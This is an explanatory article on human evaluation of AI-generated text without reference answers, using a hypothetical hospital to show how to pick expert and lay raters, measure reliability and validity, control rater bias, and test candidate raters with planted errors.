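# Human evaluation of generated text without reference answers: choosing raters, briefing them and controlling their bias

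## Judging generated text without a correct answer to compare it with

In human evaluation of generated text, people judge what an AI system has written. Developers use it to choose between systems or to decide whether one is fit for a job, and researchers use it to check programs that score text automatically. The people who judge are called raters, and each quality they judge, such as correctness or style, is called a criterion.

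A hypothetical hospital wants software to draft replies to patients' questions and must choose between two products, system A and system B. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* counts 35 studies of AI-drafted replies from 2023 to 2025, some of them live pilots. Raters often judged the drafts as good as clinicians' own answers or better. The hospital has plenty of old questions on file, but it doesn't have a correct reply to each of them.

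### How scoring against a reference works

A reference answer, also called gold data, is a text or label that people have accepted as correct in advance so that a program can score an output against it. *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations* (2025) divides evaluation methods into reference-based ones, which need such an answer, and reference-free ones, which don't.

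Scoring a multiple-choice answer is trivial, but scoring a paragraph means measuring how closely it resembles a reference text. Older programs, of which BLEU and ROUGE are the best known, count the words or short runs of words that the output shares with the reference. If the reference is "Do not eat for six hours before the operation", a draft that reads "Do not eat for two hours before the operation" shares eight of its nine words and is dangerously wrong. "Stop food six hours ahead of your surgery" shares only two words and is right. *LLM-based NLG Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the long-standing fault of traditional methods, which compare surface form and so give low scores to text that expresses the same meaning in other words.

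Newer programs, such as BERTScore, compare meanings using the numerical representation that a language model gives each text. Their scores match human judgement better than those of older programs, but still not closely. *Lexara-RF* (2026), a study of assistants that answer questions about data, reported correlations with human judgement of 0.18 for BLEU, 0.24 for a version of ROUGE and 0.46 for BERTScore. A correlation of 1 would mean that the program's scores rose and fell exactly with people's, and 0 would mean that the two were unrelated.

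### Why there may be no reference

Often a task has many good answers. A news summary should be faithful, fluent and complete on the main points, and many different summaries can meet all three requirements. According to *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations*, one reference or a handful can hardly cover the possible answers to an open-ended task. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, describe medium- and long-form writing as tasks that lack reference answers. Scoring against a reference anyway can reverse a ranking. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) recounts a 2022 experiment in which people preferred the summaries of GPT-3, an early large language model, even though those summaries scored lower on reference-based metrics.

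For other tasks, a usable reference could exist if someone paid for it. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, tested AI models on work from 44 occupations, using tasks that take an experienced professional seven hours on average. Writing one solution for each of the 1,320 tasks in the full set would therefore take more than 9,000 hours of expert time. OpenAI did collect expert solutions, but it did not grade the models by how closely their work resembled them. Instead, other professionals in the same occupation ranked the experts' and models' deliverables together, unlabelled, and each comparison took over an hour.

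The most recent reason is that systems have caught up with the people who would write the references, and a system that writes better than its reference loses marks wherever it improves on it. The clearest evidence comes from translation, where annotators for the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) mark errors in the human reference as well as in the machine output. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, reviewed three years of these results. The human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. Depending on the pair, between 19% and 87% of the reference segments contained at least one marked error, but this share is a poor guide to rank, because the English–Chinese reference of 2022 had errors in 86% of its segments and still beat every machine. The rankings are stronger evidence, and they continued in the same direction.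 Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, found human translations in the top group for only six of 15 pairs. A year later WMT (2026) expected to have references for only some of its language pairs, and those were machine translations that people had corrected or that software had selected.

### A missing text, a missing verdict, a missing outcome

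The hospital has no reference text, meaning a model reply, for any question. It may also have no agreed label, meaning a verdict such as "correct" or "unsafe" on each draft. It has no record of later outcomes either, so nobody knows whether the patient who read the reply fasted properly or recovered. People describe all three gaps as "no gold data", but one kind of data can be missing while another is obtainable.

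Assigning a label, for instance, does not require a reference text. Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, studied 1,285 exchanges between surgical patients at the Mayo Clinic and an AI assistant. Two doctors classified every exchange independently and discussed any disagreements, with a third doctor if necessary. Their consensus became the label. By that standard the assistant had handled 72.2% of the exchanges correctly, and nobody had to write ideal replies for comparison. The method depends on raters being able to reach a consensus. The professionals in *GDPval* agreed with one another in 71% of their comparisons. They were weighing style and format along with accuracy, so some of the remaining disagreement was probably legitimate difference of taste, which more discussion would not turn into a matter of fact.

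A text's effect on its readers is the hardest evidence to obtain. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* describes a comparison on 195 patient questions from a public forum, in which health professionals preferred a chatbot's answer to a doctor's in 78.6% of evaluations. The raters were not patients, and the study did not measure anyone's health. In *Human Evaluation*, the computer scientist Ehud Reiter describes a study that did measure the effect on readers. Smokers filled in a questionnaire and then received a computer-written letter based on their answers, a fixed letter, or a short thank-you note. Six months later the researchers asked who had stopped smoking and checked the answers with saliva samples. The fixed letter had worked as well as the tailored one or better, which ratings collected when the letters were sent could not have shown.

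### What people can do in place of an answer key

Reiter's lecture has examples of all four kinds of measurement available. In direct rating, a rater scores one text on a scale. For example, doctors who tried a program that writes up consultations answered questions about it on a scale from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, a rater sees two texts and picks the better one. Offshore oil workers compared marine weather forecasts this way, and sometimes preferred the computer's to the forecaster's. Either method can work without a reference text, because raters can recognise a good reply without seeing a model answer.

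Error marking requires more of the rater, who goes through the text, marks each mistake and says what kind it is. For example, a doctor found "no family history of bowel issues" in the notes of a patient whose father had had colon cancer. If several raters mark the same text and settle their differences, the result is the missing label. Error marking is Reiter's default, and he warns that ratings and rankings work poorly on texts of near-human quality. The methods can also be combined. In 2026, WMT's annotators first marked the errors in a translation and then scored it from 0 to 100, with three systems' versions on the screen together.

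The remaining option is to measure how well people do a task with the text, which comes closest to the missing outcome. Researchers timed doctors as they corrected the computer's consultation notes. After the program went into real use, correcting a note took on average 9% less time than writing one from scratch had. Such figures depend on screen layout and training as well as on the writing, but they can contradict what people say they like. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites an old experiment on computer menus in which participants preferred the two-level design although they worked faster and made fewer errors with the one-level design. Something similar seems to happen with drafted replies to patients. In the pilots that the review of patient portals covers, many clinicians felt that the drafts lightened their load, but measured time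 savings were inconsistent and nearly every draft needed editing. A hospital therefore can't learn from ratings alone whether its staff will save time.

### Validity, reliability and two kinds of error

Once ratings take the place of an answer key, they are the measuring instrument, and an instrument can be wrong in two ways. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, borrow the vocabulary for this from educational testing. Behind each observed score they assume a true score, the one a text or system deserves on the criterion. The gap between the two is measurement error:

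observed score = true score + bias + random error

Random error differs from one rating to the next and averages out to zero over many repetitions. For example, one rater may be tired and harsh in the morning, while another is generous after lunch. Bias pushes ratings consistently in one direction, so repetition does not remove it. Rater bias comes from the raters' judgement, such as a preference for long answers. Volunteer bias occurs when people who take part would answer differently from those who do not.

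Reliability is the degree to which ratings would be the same if repeated. Xiao and colleagues define it as the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from true differences between systems. If true quality has a variance of 0.3 across systems and random error adds 0.1, reliability is 0.3 / 0.4, or 0.75. Validity is the degree to which ratings measure what the evaluators say they measure. Raters who think they are judging correctness but are responding to polish may produce ratings that are very reliable but not valid. Inter-rater agreement, which is how often raters give the same judgement (usually corrected for chance), does not reveal this problem, because two raters impressed by the same polish will agree.

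More ratings cure only one of these errors. Suppose system A's drafts deserve 3.5 out of 5 for correctness, raters add 0.4 on average because the drafts are long, and single ratings scatter around that average independently, with a standard deviation of 1 point:

- 4 ratings: expected average 3.5 + 0.4 = 3.9, typical random error 1/√4 = 0.5
- 400 ratings: expected average 3.5 + 0.4 = 3.9, typical random error 1/√400 = 0.05

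Collecting a hundred times as many ratings has made the random error ten times smaller but has not changed the 0.4 that raters add for length. Now suppose that B's drafts also deserve 3.5 but are short, so raters add nothing to their scores. With four ratings each, the hospital would probably see the difference between A and B as noise, but with 400 it would confidently buy A, even though A's drafts are no better.

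### Why an LLM judge still needs human raters

An LLM judge is a large language model that rates the output of language models using criteria in its instructions. It can do most of what human raters do, such as give scores, choose between two texts, rank several, answer yes-or-no questions or list errors, and it is much cheaper and faster. But someone has to check whether the judge is right, and without reference answers, people usually do this by comparing its ratings with human ones. WMT's 2026 contest for automatic scorers, for example, which had GPT-5.6 Terra among its baselines, ranked the entries by their correlation with human scores.

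The Mayo Clinic study shows this dependence. It mainly tested an LLM judge, which gave the same classification as the doctors in 93.1% of exchanges. That is a good result, especially since the judge and the assistant both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and LLM judges tend to favour their own writing. But of the 357 responses that the doctors had found wrong, the judge passed 35, about one in ten, as correct. The hospital could not have calculated either figure without the doctors' labels.

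A good result on one criterion also does not guarantee a good result on another. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and LLMs ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A judge can also be reliable without being valid. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) mentions two small judges that gave nearly the same scores every time but correlated only weakly with a human panel.

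LLM judges can also become unreliable when developers tune their systems to score well with them. The automatic ranking at WMT in 2025, which rested partly on LLM judges, put one system first in all but one language pair, but human evaluation then placed it considerably lower. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) had warned that developers might have tuned their systems to such judges, and had said that the human results would take precedence. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), an LLM judge gave corrected machine translations an average rank of 1.3 and translations that people wrote from scratch 13.3. The corrected translations may have been better, or the judge may favour text that stays close to the source. The developers concluded that only human judgements could determine which explanation was right.

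Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, object that the human ratings used to check automated judges are often poor themselves, with vague instructions and criteria that change meaning from study to study. Noise in the human ratings also limits the correlation a judge can reach. If their reliability is 0.5, even a flawless judge cannot be expected to correlate with them above √0.5, or about 0.71. The objection is sound and is a reason to collect human ratings more carefully. Kim's proposal also depends on human ratings. A judge rates everything, people rate a planned subsample, and the estimate uses the human ratings to correct the judge's.

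### The hospital's evaluation

The hospital draws a sample of past questions, removes the names and has A and B each draft a reply to every one. It has no reference answers. Raters judge the drafts on four criteria: correctness (is it medically true?), relevance (does it answer what the patient asked?), risk warning (does it tell the patient what could go wrong and when to seek help?) and clarity (can the patient follow it?). The first three follow *CQA-Eval* (2025), a study of how to rate answers to clinical questions. Keeping them apart matters, because the better system on one may be the worse on another. The decisions that remain come in roughly this order:

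1. Whose judgement does each criterion need? Expert raters have training or practice in the subject or craft it concerns; lay raters have none and usually stand for ordinary readers. The people whose judgement the result is meant to stand for are the target population.
2. Which experts qualify, and how can the hospital test them?
3. If it relies on volunteers, how far might volunteer bias shift the result, and can post-stratification (reweighting groups of raters to match their shares in the target population) repair it?
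4. What should the instructions, examples and scales look like, and how can the hospital hide which system wrote which draft?
5. Which rater biases should it expect, and how can it detect them?
6. How can it tell good raters from careless ones with no answer key?
7. What if raters hand the work to a chatbot?
8. How many raters and how many questions are enough?
9. What must it report so that others can judge the result?

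## Experts or ordinary readers: whose judgement the question calls for

The hospital could ask doctors or patients to judge the drafts. A doctor will notice a wrong dose that most patients would miss. But the hospital has few doctors to spare, and their time is expensive. Doctors also already know what a reply is meant to explain, so it is hard for them to tell whether a patient would follow it. Patients are easier to find, and the hospital can choose them to resemble the people who will receive the replies, but they can't judge medical content they don't know.

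Experts cost more partly because they take longer. *Beyond Prompts* (2026), a study of translation evaluation, used 35 professional translators, who had passed a test and an interview, and 82 assessors, who needed no degree or professional experience in translation. The translators spent a median of 14 minutes on each segment, and the assessors spent 5. Paying for experts is worthwhile only if their judgements differ from those of ordinary readers. In studies of both fiction and translation, the choice of raters has changed which text was rated higher.

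### Two groups of readers, one set of passages

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, recruited 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing. They asked these writers and three AI models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) to write passages of up to 450 words, each in the style of one of 50 well-known authors, such as Margaret Atwood or Han Kang. Writers and models received 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a summary of what the new passage should contain. For each of 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on that author's complete works.

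The 28 writers then served as expert raters but never judged their own passages. The lay raters were 516 college-educated readers from Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants. Each rater saw a human passage and an AI passage in random order, without knowing which was which, and picked the better-written one. In a separate task, they were also shown a passage by the author being imitated and picked the closer imitation. Three experts and either 19 or 21 lay readers judged each pair on each question, for a total of 10,920 judgements.

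The researchers report the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a passage that raters choose 75% of the time has odds of 0.75 / 0.25, or 3. The odds ratio here is the AI passage's odds of winning divided by the human passage's odds. Because one passage wins whenever the other loses, the ratio depends only on p, the probability that raters choose the AI passage:

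odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)] ÷ [(1 − p) / p] = [p / (1 − p)]²

Raters preferred the AI text if the odds ratio is above 1 and the human text if it is below 1. The odds ratio is the square of the odds that a rater chose the AI passage, so it makes preferences look more extreme than they are. An odds ratio of 0.13 looks like a preference of almost eight to one for human writing, but its square root is 0.36, so raters chose the AI passage about 27% of the time. The table gives each odds ratio with the share of choices for the AI passage.

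| Question | AI text | Experts | Lay readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which is better written? | Prompted | 0.13 (27%) | 1.82 (57%) |
| Which is closer to the author's style? | Prompted | 0.16 (29%) | 1.06 (51%) |
| Which is better written? | Fine-tuned | 1.87 (58%) | 5.42 (70%) |
| Which is closer to the author's style? | Fine-tuned | 8.16 (74%) | 16.65 (80%) |

A publisher would have rejected the prompted passages after testing them on experts, but would have been mildly encouraged after testing them on lay readers. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for writing quality was 0.06 to 0.28 among experts and 1.53 to 2.15 among lay readers. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI text, and lay readers still favoured it more strongly.

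Habits in the models' prose explain part of the disagreement. The researchers ran every passage through Pangram, a program that estimates whether a machine wrote a text. The higher a prompted passage scored as machine-written, the less the experts liked it, whereas lay readers did not mark such passages down. Clichés accounted for about 16% of this effect among the experts. After fine-tuning, they accounted for almost none of it, and the share of AI passages that Pangram recognised fell from 97% to 3%. The gap between the groups therefore depended on the text as well as on the readers. Newer models have different habits, so the 27% is weak evidence about them. The finding that a verdict can reverse from one group of readers to another is likely to last longer, but an evaluator would have to measure the gap again for each new system.

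A follow-up, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), used the same 28 experts with 131 lay judges, so it is not an independent replication. It counted majority votes on each pair. Human writing won 82.7% of the prompted pairs among experts and 44.0% among lay judges. The experts' figure exceeds the main study's 73% largely because a majority vote exaggerates a preference. If three raters each independently prefer the human passage 73% of the time, the majority prefers it 82% of the time. After fine-tuning, AI writing won 62.2% of pairs among experts and 68.9% among lay judges, and the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant, though it still was in the main study. The follow-up had only 90 majority votes from each group, so it could easily have missed a difference of that size.

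The follow-up is more useful for the reasons raters gave. Lay judges praised writing that flowed and was easy to follow. Experts wrote longer explanations (126 words on average, against 79) and discussed the narrator's point of view, the imagery and the rhythm of sentences, often quoting the line they meant. One lay judge complained about "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, a novelist known for long sentences. The complaint is fair as a judgement of readability, but it doesn't show that the passage imitates Wallace badly.

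### Noise or taste

Experts agreed with one another much more than lay readers did. Kappa, the usual measure, corrects agreement for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Experts agreed with each other about the quality of prompted text more than lay readers did, with a kappa of 0.41 against 0.08. If chance agreement is 50%, two experts picked the same passage in about 70% of pairs and two lay readers in 54%. After fine-tuning, kappa was 0.67 among experts and only 0.12 among lay readers.

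Chakrabarty and colleagues had expected low agreement among lay readers because they think ordinary readers' tastes are diverse. Random clicking can't fully explain the low agreement, because it would produce an odds ratio near 1, and the lay readers' ratios for quality were 1.82 and then 5.42. The researchers also excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison or used AI to write the required explanations. But a mixture of attentive and careless readers would also fit the results. Kappa can't distinguish careless choices from consistent differences in taste, since both lower it. Researchers could test for carelessness by showing the same readers the same pairs again a few weeks later. Most of their choices should stay the same if they reflect taste, and many should change if they were careless.

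What an average means depends on whether the disagreement is noise or taste. If it is noise, 57% describes a weak preference that most lay readers share. If it is taste, the 57% may combine one group that loves the AI passages with another, nearly as large, that dislikes them, and a publisher would want to know about both.

In neither case does low agreement disqualify lay raters. The reliability of an average of k ratings is approximately

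k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where r is the correlation between two single raters. With kappa standing in for r, three experts at 0.41 give a reliability of 0.68 and 19 lay readers at 0.08 give 0.62. The study's lay averages were therefore nearly as repeatable as its expert averages, but it took six times as many people to produce them. Two fairly repeatable averages pointed in opposite directions, which suggests that the groups were judging different qualities under the same name.

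### Why studies of AI fiction contradict each other

Before this study, published comparisons of AI and human fiction had reached opposite conclusions. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, suspected that the readers were the reason and reanalysed five datasets with 1,471 stories and 101 raters. The share of comparisons in which raters preferred the AI text varied enormously:

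- 57.6% among business students, who read film synopses by ordinary writers and by a small language model
- 23.0% among literature students, who read short stories by people and by 12 different models
- 13.1% among six literary experts, who read synopses by the novelist Patricio Pron and by GPT-4
- 2.2% among critics and professional writers, who read stories from *The New Yorker* and by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3

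To find out what each reader responded to, the researchers measured 17 features of every story, such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary and changes of mood. For each reader, they trained a statistical model that used the differences in these features between two stories to predict which one the reader would prefer. A program then sorted the readers into two groups by how heavily their models relied on each feature, with no information about who was an expert.

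One group, mostly lay readers, made choices that depended on sentence structure, vocabulary and readability. The choices of the other group, mostly experts, depended more on the range of themes, sentence rhythm, rhetorical variety and shifts of mood. The first group could therefore favour a readable story with rich vocabulary even when the second group preferred the alternative.

This explanation is plausible, but the data cannot fully establish it. No dataset includes both lay and expert judgements of the same stories. The experts mostly compared early chatbots with accomplished professionals, while the business students compared a small model with ordinary writers, so the drop from 57.6% to 2.2% reflects stronger human competition as well as more demanding readers. The sorting into groups may also partly reflect differences between the stories. The best evidence against that objection is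 that the literature students judged stories from a single set and still ended up in both groups. Chakrabarty and colleagues give stronger evidence that readers matter, because both of their groups judged the same pairs, and Marco and colleagues add an account of what the groups may be weighing.

### What translation evaluators learned

Machine translation evaluators faced the same problem earlier, though for them it concerned accuracy more than taste. In 2018 Microsoft researchers announced that their Chinese–English system had reached parity with human translators, based on ratings by bilingual crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online). For *Attaining the Unattainable?*, Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) asked two professional translators and three bilingual researchers with no translation qualification to rank some of the same translations. The professionals ranked the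 human translation clearly ahead of Microsoft's, while the researchers' rankings showed no significant difference between the two. The professionals also agreed with each other more (a kappa of 0.254 against 0.130), though even 0.254 is low.

Five raters are very few, but the result fits an earlier comparison across 11 languages that Toral and colleagues cite. In every language, crowd workers scored machine translations higher than professionals did and corrected very little when asked to edit them.

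Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) made the most thorough comparison in *Experts, Errors, and Context*. They took ten translations of each test set from WMT's 2020 campaign, some by machines and some by people, and had crowd workers and professional translators score them. Both groups used the same scale from 0 to 6, so a difference in scale cannot explain the results. For Chinese–English, the crowd ranked a machine translation first and the two human translations second and seventh, while the professionals ranked the two human translations first and second. For English–German, the crowd workers were more generous and barely separated good translations from mediocre ones. Their average scores all fell between 4.85 and 5.31, while the professionals' ranged from 3.32 to 5.16.

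One of the German translations was a human one that linguists had reworded as freely as they could. The professionals ranked it above every machine translation, but the crowd workers ranked it below two of them. Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowd workers favour literal translations, which are easier to check against the original. When a separate group of professionals marked individual errors instead of giving scores, the ranking hardly changed. In this study, the choice of raters mattered more than the choice between the two methods.

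*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with more recent systems. Its annotators followed nearly the same procedure as WMT's but had to meet stricter requirements. They found 3.34 errors per segment, compared with 0.65 for WMT's annotators, but they also spent about two and a half minutes on each segment, compared with 34 seconds. They may therefore have found some of the extra errors through patience rather than knowledge, and a longer list of errors is not necessarily more accurate.

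WMT has changed its practice. In 2020 it used crowd workers for translations into English and a mixture of researchers and translators for translations out of English. In 2025, Kocmi and colleagues used professional annotators for the human evaluation. For 2026, WMT announced that people would judge every system except obviously broken ones, and that it would no longer use automatic scores to drop the weakest systems beforehand. In its call for participants, WMT left the exact annotation procedure for later and didn't state what qualifications the annotators would need.

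The 2026 results contain 102,060 annotated items and more than 561,000 marked errors from 48 systems, according to the reanalysis in *In the Blind* (2026). But only about a fifth of the translated segments have more than one annotation, so nobody can check whether annotators agree on the rest.

### Where "experts are right" and "users are right" break down

Relying on experts is a good way to find mistakes, as long as nobody treats their judgements as definitive. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2026) had annotators review error marks made earlier by the same annotator, another annotator or a program. The second pass improved the annotations, mostly by catching errors the first had missed.

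Experts also miss errors when they see too little of the text. In *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020) asked professional translators which of two translations better conveyed the meaning of the original, allowing ties. With single sentences, the translators chose the machine's version 49.5% of the time and the human one 41.4%, not a significant difference. With whole news articles, they chose the human version 52.0% of the time and the machine's 37.0%.

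On matters of taste, the case for experts is weaker. The 28 writers in the fiction study came from similar programmes in one country, so their agreement may owe as much to shared training as to a shared eye for quality. They were also comparing fellow writers' work with machine output, and some may have recognised the machine's style and held it against the passage. Chakrabarty and Dhillon later interviewed 21 of them and told them which of the passages they had preferred were by AI. Many said they could no longer trust their judgement, and one worried about having looked mainly for readability, which lay judges had rewarded. Even if the experts had judged the prose perfectly, their preferences would have predicted those of lay readers poorly.

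Users are almost by definition the right judges of which text they prefer, but they can miss errors in a text that looks correct. Someone who reads no Chinese cannot tell that a fluent English translation has lost half of the original meaning, and a patient who has never had an operation may not know that two hours without food beforehand is too short. Users can also be mistaken about what helps them, as when participants in the menu experiment preferred the design that slowed them down.

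It also matters which users the evaluator asks. The 516 lay readers all had degrees, were born in Britain or the United States and had a perfect record of accepted work on Prolific. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe them as broadly representative of people who buy books, which somewhat overstates the match. They would represent a hospital's patients much less well, because many patients are older, did not go to college or speak English as a second language. Preferences between models may also differ with age.

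### Choosing raters criterion by criterion

Both rules assume that quality is one thing and that one group must be the better judge of it. It is more useful to take each criterion separately and ask whether a typical reader could be wrong about it without noticing. A reply can give the wrong fasting time whether or not anybody spots it, so correctness needs raters who would spot it. The same goes for most kinds of harm. If patients say that they find a reply confusing or prefer another one, though, a doctor has no grounds for overruling them. This gives a simple rule:

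- For correctness and harm, use raters with the expertise to detect the errors that matter.
- For clarity and preference, use people from the target population.
- Where both groups have a legitimate claim, ask both and report their answers separately.

When patients rate a reply's clarity, they know whether it confused them, but they can misunderstand it without realising. The hospital should therefore also ask them what the reply tells them to do, such as when to stop eating before the operation. A doctor can then check their answers.

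Broad criteria such as "overall quality" or "helpfulness" are hard to assign to either experts or lay readers because they mix several questions. In the fiction study, the experts apparently took "better written" to mean skilful, while many of the lay readers took it to mean easy to read. An evaluator can split such a criterion into parts, or keep it and treat the answers as preferences.

Expert and lay votes need separate reporting because a combined figure depends on how many people of each kind took part. Each prompted pair in the fiction study received three expert votes and 19 lay votes on quality. The AI passages win about 53% of the time if all the votes are pooled, but only 42% if the two groups are given equal weight. The weighting therefore determines whether the AI appears to be the better writer, and neither figure describes what either group thought. Chakrabarty and colleagues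 kept the groups apart in their main results but pooled them when they reported success author by author. Lay readers supplied 21 of every 24 votes in that part, so the finding that fine-tuned models beat parity on quality for 28 of 30 authors mostly reflects lay readers' judgements.

### The hospital's raters

The hospital has four criteria, and the rule assigns them as follows.

| Criterion | Raters | Reason |
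|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Clinicians who know the specialty | Patients would miss many medical errors |
| Risk warning | Clinicians who know the specialty | Raters must know which dangers are likely and which are urgent |
| Relevance | Clinicians and patients, reported separately | Patients know what they would want answered, and clinicians may see a more serious question behind the one asked |
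| Clarity | Patients | They have to understand the reply without medical training |

Relevance is the criterion on which experts and ordinary readers are most likely to disagree for good reasons. Suppose a patient asks whether she can take a painkiller for calf pain after surgery. System A names a safe painkiller. System B replies that calf pain after an operation can be a sign of a blood clot and that she should call the ward today. Patients may well think that A answered the question and B avoided it, while clinicians would say that B answered the question that mattered. If the hospital averaged the two opinions, it would miss the most useful lesson from this pair of replies, that B's needs a sentence about painkillers.

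Some criteria should also count more than others. Suppose that clinicians find a dangerous error in nine of A's 200 drafts and in two of B's, while patients find A clearer in 60% of comparisons. A single combined score could put A ahead, even though clear writing does not make up for a dangerous error and may make it worse, because a patient is more likely to follow a clear instruction. The hospital would do better to set a limit on dangerous errors first and then compare clarity only among systems that stay within it. If only B stays within the limit, the hospital can still learn from the patients' ratings that B's drafts need plainer wording.

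If staff will edit the drafts before sending them, the hospital also needs to know how much work each system saves. For that question, the doctors and nurses who will do the editing are the target population rather than an expert group, so the hospital should choose raters who resemble them, including people who write slowly or dislike the software.

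## Choosing and testing expert raters

The hospital has decided that clinicians who know the specialty will judge whether the drafts are correct and include the right warnings. A senior surgeon, a nurse in the preoperative clinic and a recently retired anaesthetist all fit that description, but they may not all notice that a draft gives fasting advice from an old guideline.

### What a job title is worth

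Evaluators can seldom check whether raters' job titles reflect their skill, because nobody knows the right verdicts. Telling AI writing from human writing is an exception, since researchers know who wrote each text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked five freelancers to sort 60 news and magazine articles, half written by people and half by GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Four of the freelancers did little better than chance. On average, they recognised 56.7% of the AI articles but also mistook 52.5% of the human articles for AI. The fifth, who edited AI text every day, was almost always right. The researchers then added four people with similar experience. On average, the five experienced raters recognised 92.7% of the AI articles and mistook 3.3% of the human articles for AI.

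Job titles would not have distinguished the weak raters from the strong ones, since the four weak raters included a professional writer and an English tutor who also worked as a copywriter and author. Self-reported confidence would not have helped much either, because the weak raters put theirs at 4.03 out of 5 and the strong raters at 4.39.

Relevant experience did not guarantee accuracy. To find the four extra raters, Russell and colleagues recruited ten people who often used language models, had edited AI text and had a professional background in writing or editing. Each candidate judged five articles that had fooled most of the original freelancers. The five candidates who got at least four right went on to judge the rest of the 60 articles, where the pass mark was 54. Only four of the ten candidates passed both stages.

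The 92.7% comes from the same 60 articles used to select the raters, so it probably includes some luck. The luck seems to have been small, since the same five people averaged true positive rates of 94% and 95% on two new batches, with false positive rates of 10% and 4%.

Job titles predicted performance better in *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026), in which 55 people built financial models under identical conditions. Senior analysts averaged 88.3 points, junior analysts 66.0 and finance students 43.2. The senior analysts had presumably spent years doing this task, whereas a professional writer may never have worked with AI text. The study also measured how well people do the work, which is not quite the same as how well they judge it. Job titles are a reasonable basis for deciding whom to test, but the candidates still need to be tested.

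### Finding candidates

Before recruiting raters, the hospital should write down what they must know to judge each criterion. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026), a study of business ideas based on patents, required technical experts to have peer-reviewed publications in the field and business experts to have experience in consulting or in developing new business. All of them needed five years in the field, and they could skip any patent they could not confidently interpret. The hospital could likewise ask anaesthetists and preoperative nurses to judge advice about fasting and medicines, and ask the nurses who take calls from discharged patients to judge the risk warnings. Both groups should be free to skip questions outside their competence.

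Where evaluators recruit affects which experts they get. *BizCompass* (2026), a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for business reasoning, found its experts through lists of certified analysts, universities, professional communities and the alumni networks of leading firms. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) left recruitment to outside vendors, who tested candidates' skills, had a recruiter or an AI interview them and checked their previous employers. Vendors save a lot of work, but they are paid to supply people, so an evaluator should ask to see the test and the pass rate. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* had 49 experts for 12 industries, and some fields had as few as two qualified annotators, so one person's habits could decide the result.

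A doctor's licence is easy to check in a professional register, and most of these projects also set a minimum of three to five years' experience. But experience can become outdated. One of Russell and colleagues' five experts recognised between 87% and 100% of the AI articles in the first three batches. When the articles came from o1-pro, a newer model, the same expert recognised 16.7%, and none once the researchers had instructed o1-pro to disguise its style. This expert had taken contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and o1-pro used both. The hospital should ask when a candidate last dealt with questions like these, and should repeat its test when it evaluates a new system, because the new system may make different kinds of mistakes.

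### Testing candidates with planted errors

Russell and colleagues could grade candidate raters because they knew who had written each article. The hospital has no such answer key, but it can make one by planting errors.

1. It takes drafts by both systems on questions that the main evaluation will not use. Two clinicians who won't serve as raters check them, and the hospital keeps only the drafts that both consider sound.
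2. In half of these drafts it changes one thing. It might turn six hours without food into two, delete the advice to call about calf pain, or recommend a painkiller that interacts with a drug the patient mentioned. Mistakes that the systems have really made are the best models, because invented ones tend to be too obvious.
3. Candidates judge all the drafts without knowing how many contain an error, and say what is wrong with each one they reject. Rejecting a draft for the wrong reason doesn't count as finding the error.
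4. The hospital counts the errors found and also the sound drafts rejected, since a candidate could find every error by rejecting everything.

Suppose the test has 20 altered drafts and 20 sound ones. Dr Khan finds 18 errors but rejects 10 sound drafts. Dr Lund finds 16 errors and rejects 2 sound drafts. One way to combine the two counts is

balanced accuracy = (share of errors found + share of sound drafts accepted) / 2

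Dr Khan scores (0.90 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.70 and Dr Lund (0.80 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.85. Someone who guesses, or who rejects everything, can expect 0.50. On the same scale, the weak raters in the study of AI articles score 0.52 and the strong ones 0.95. If a missed error is much worse than a false alarm, the hospital can also set a minimum share of errors that a rater must find.

A test of this size is good enough to exclude unsuitable people, but not to rank the rest. Finding 16 errors out of 20 is compatible with a true detection rate of about 56% to 94%. People can also pass very short tests by luck. With five two-way questions and a pass mark of four, someone who guesses passes 19% of the time. Russell and colleagues could accept that risk because a long test followed.

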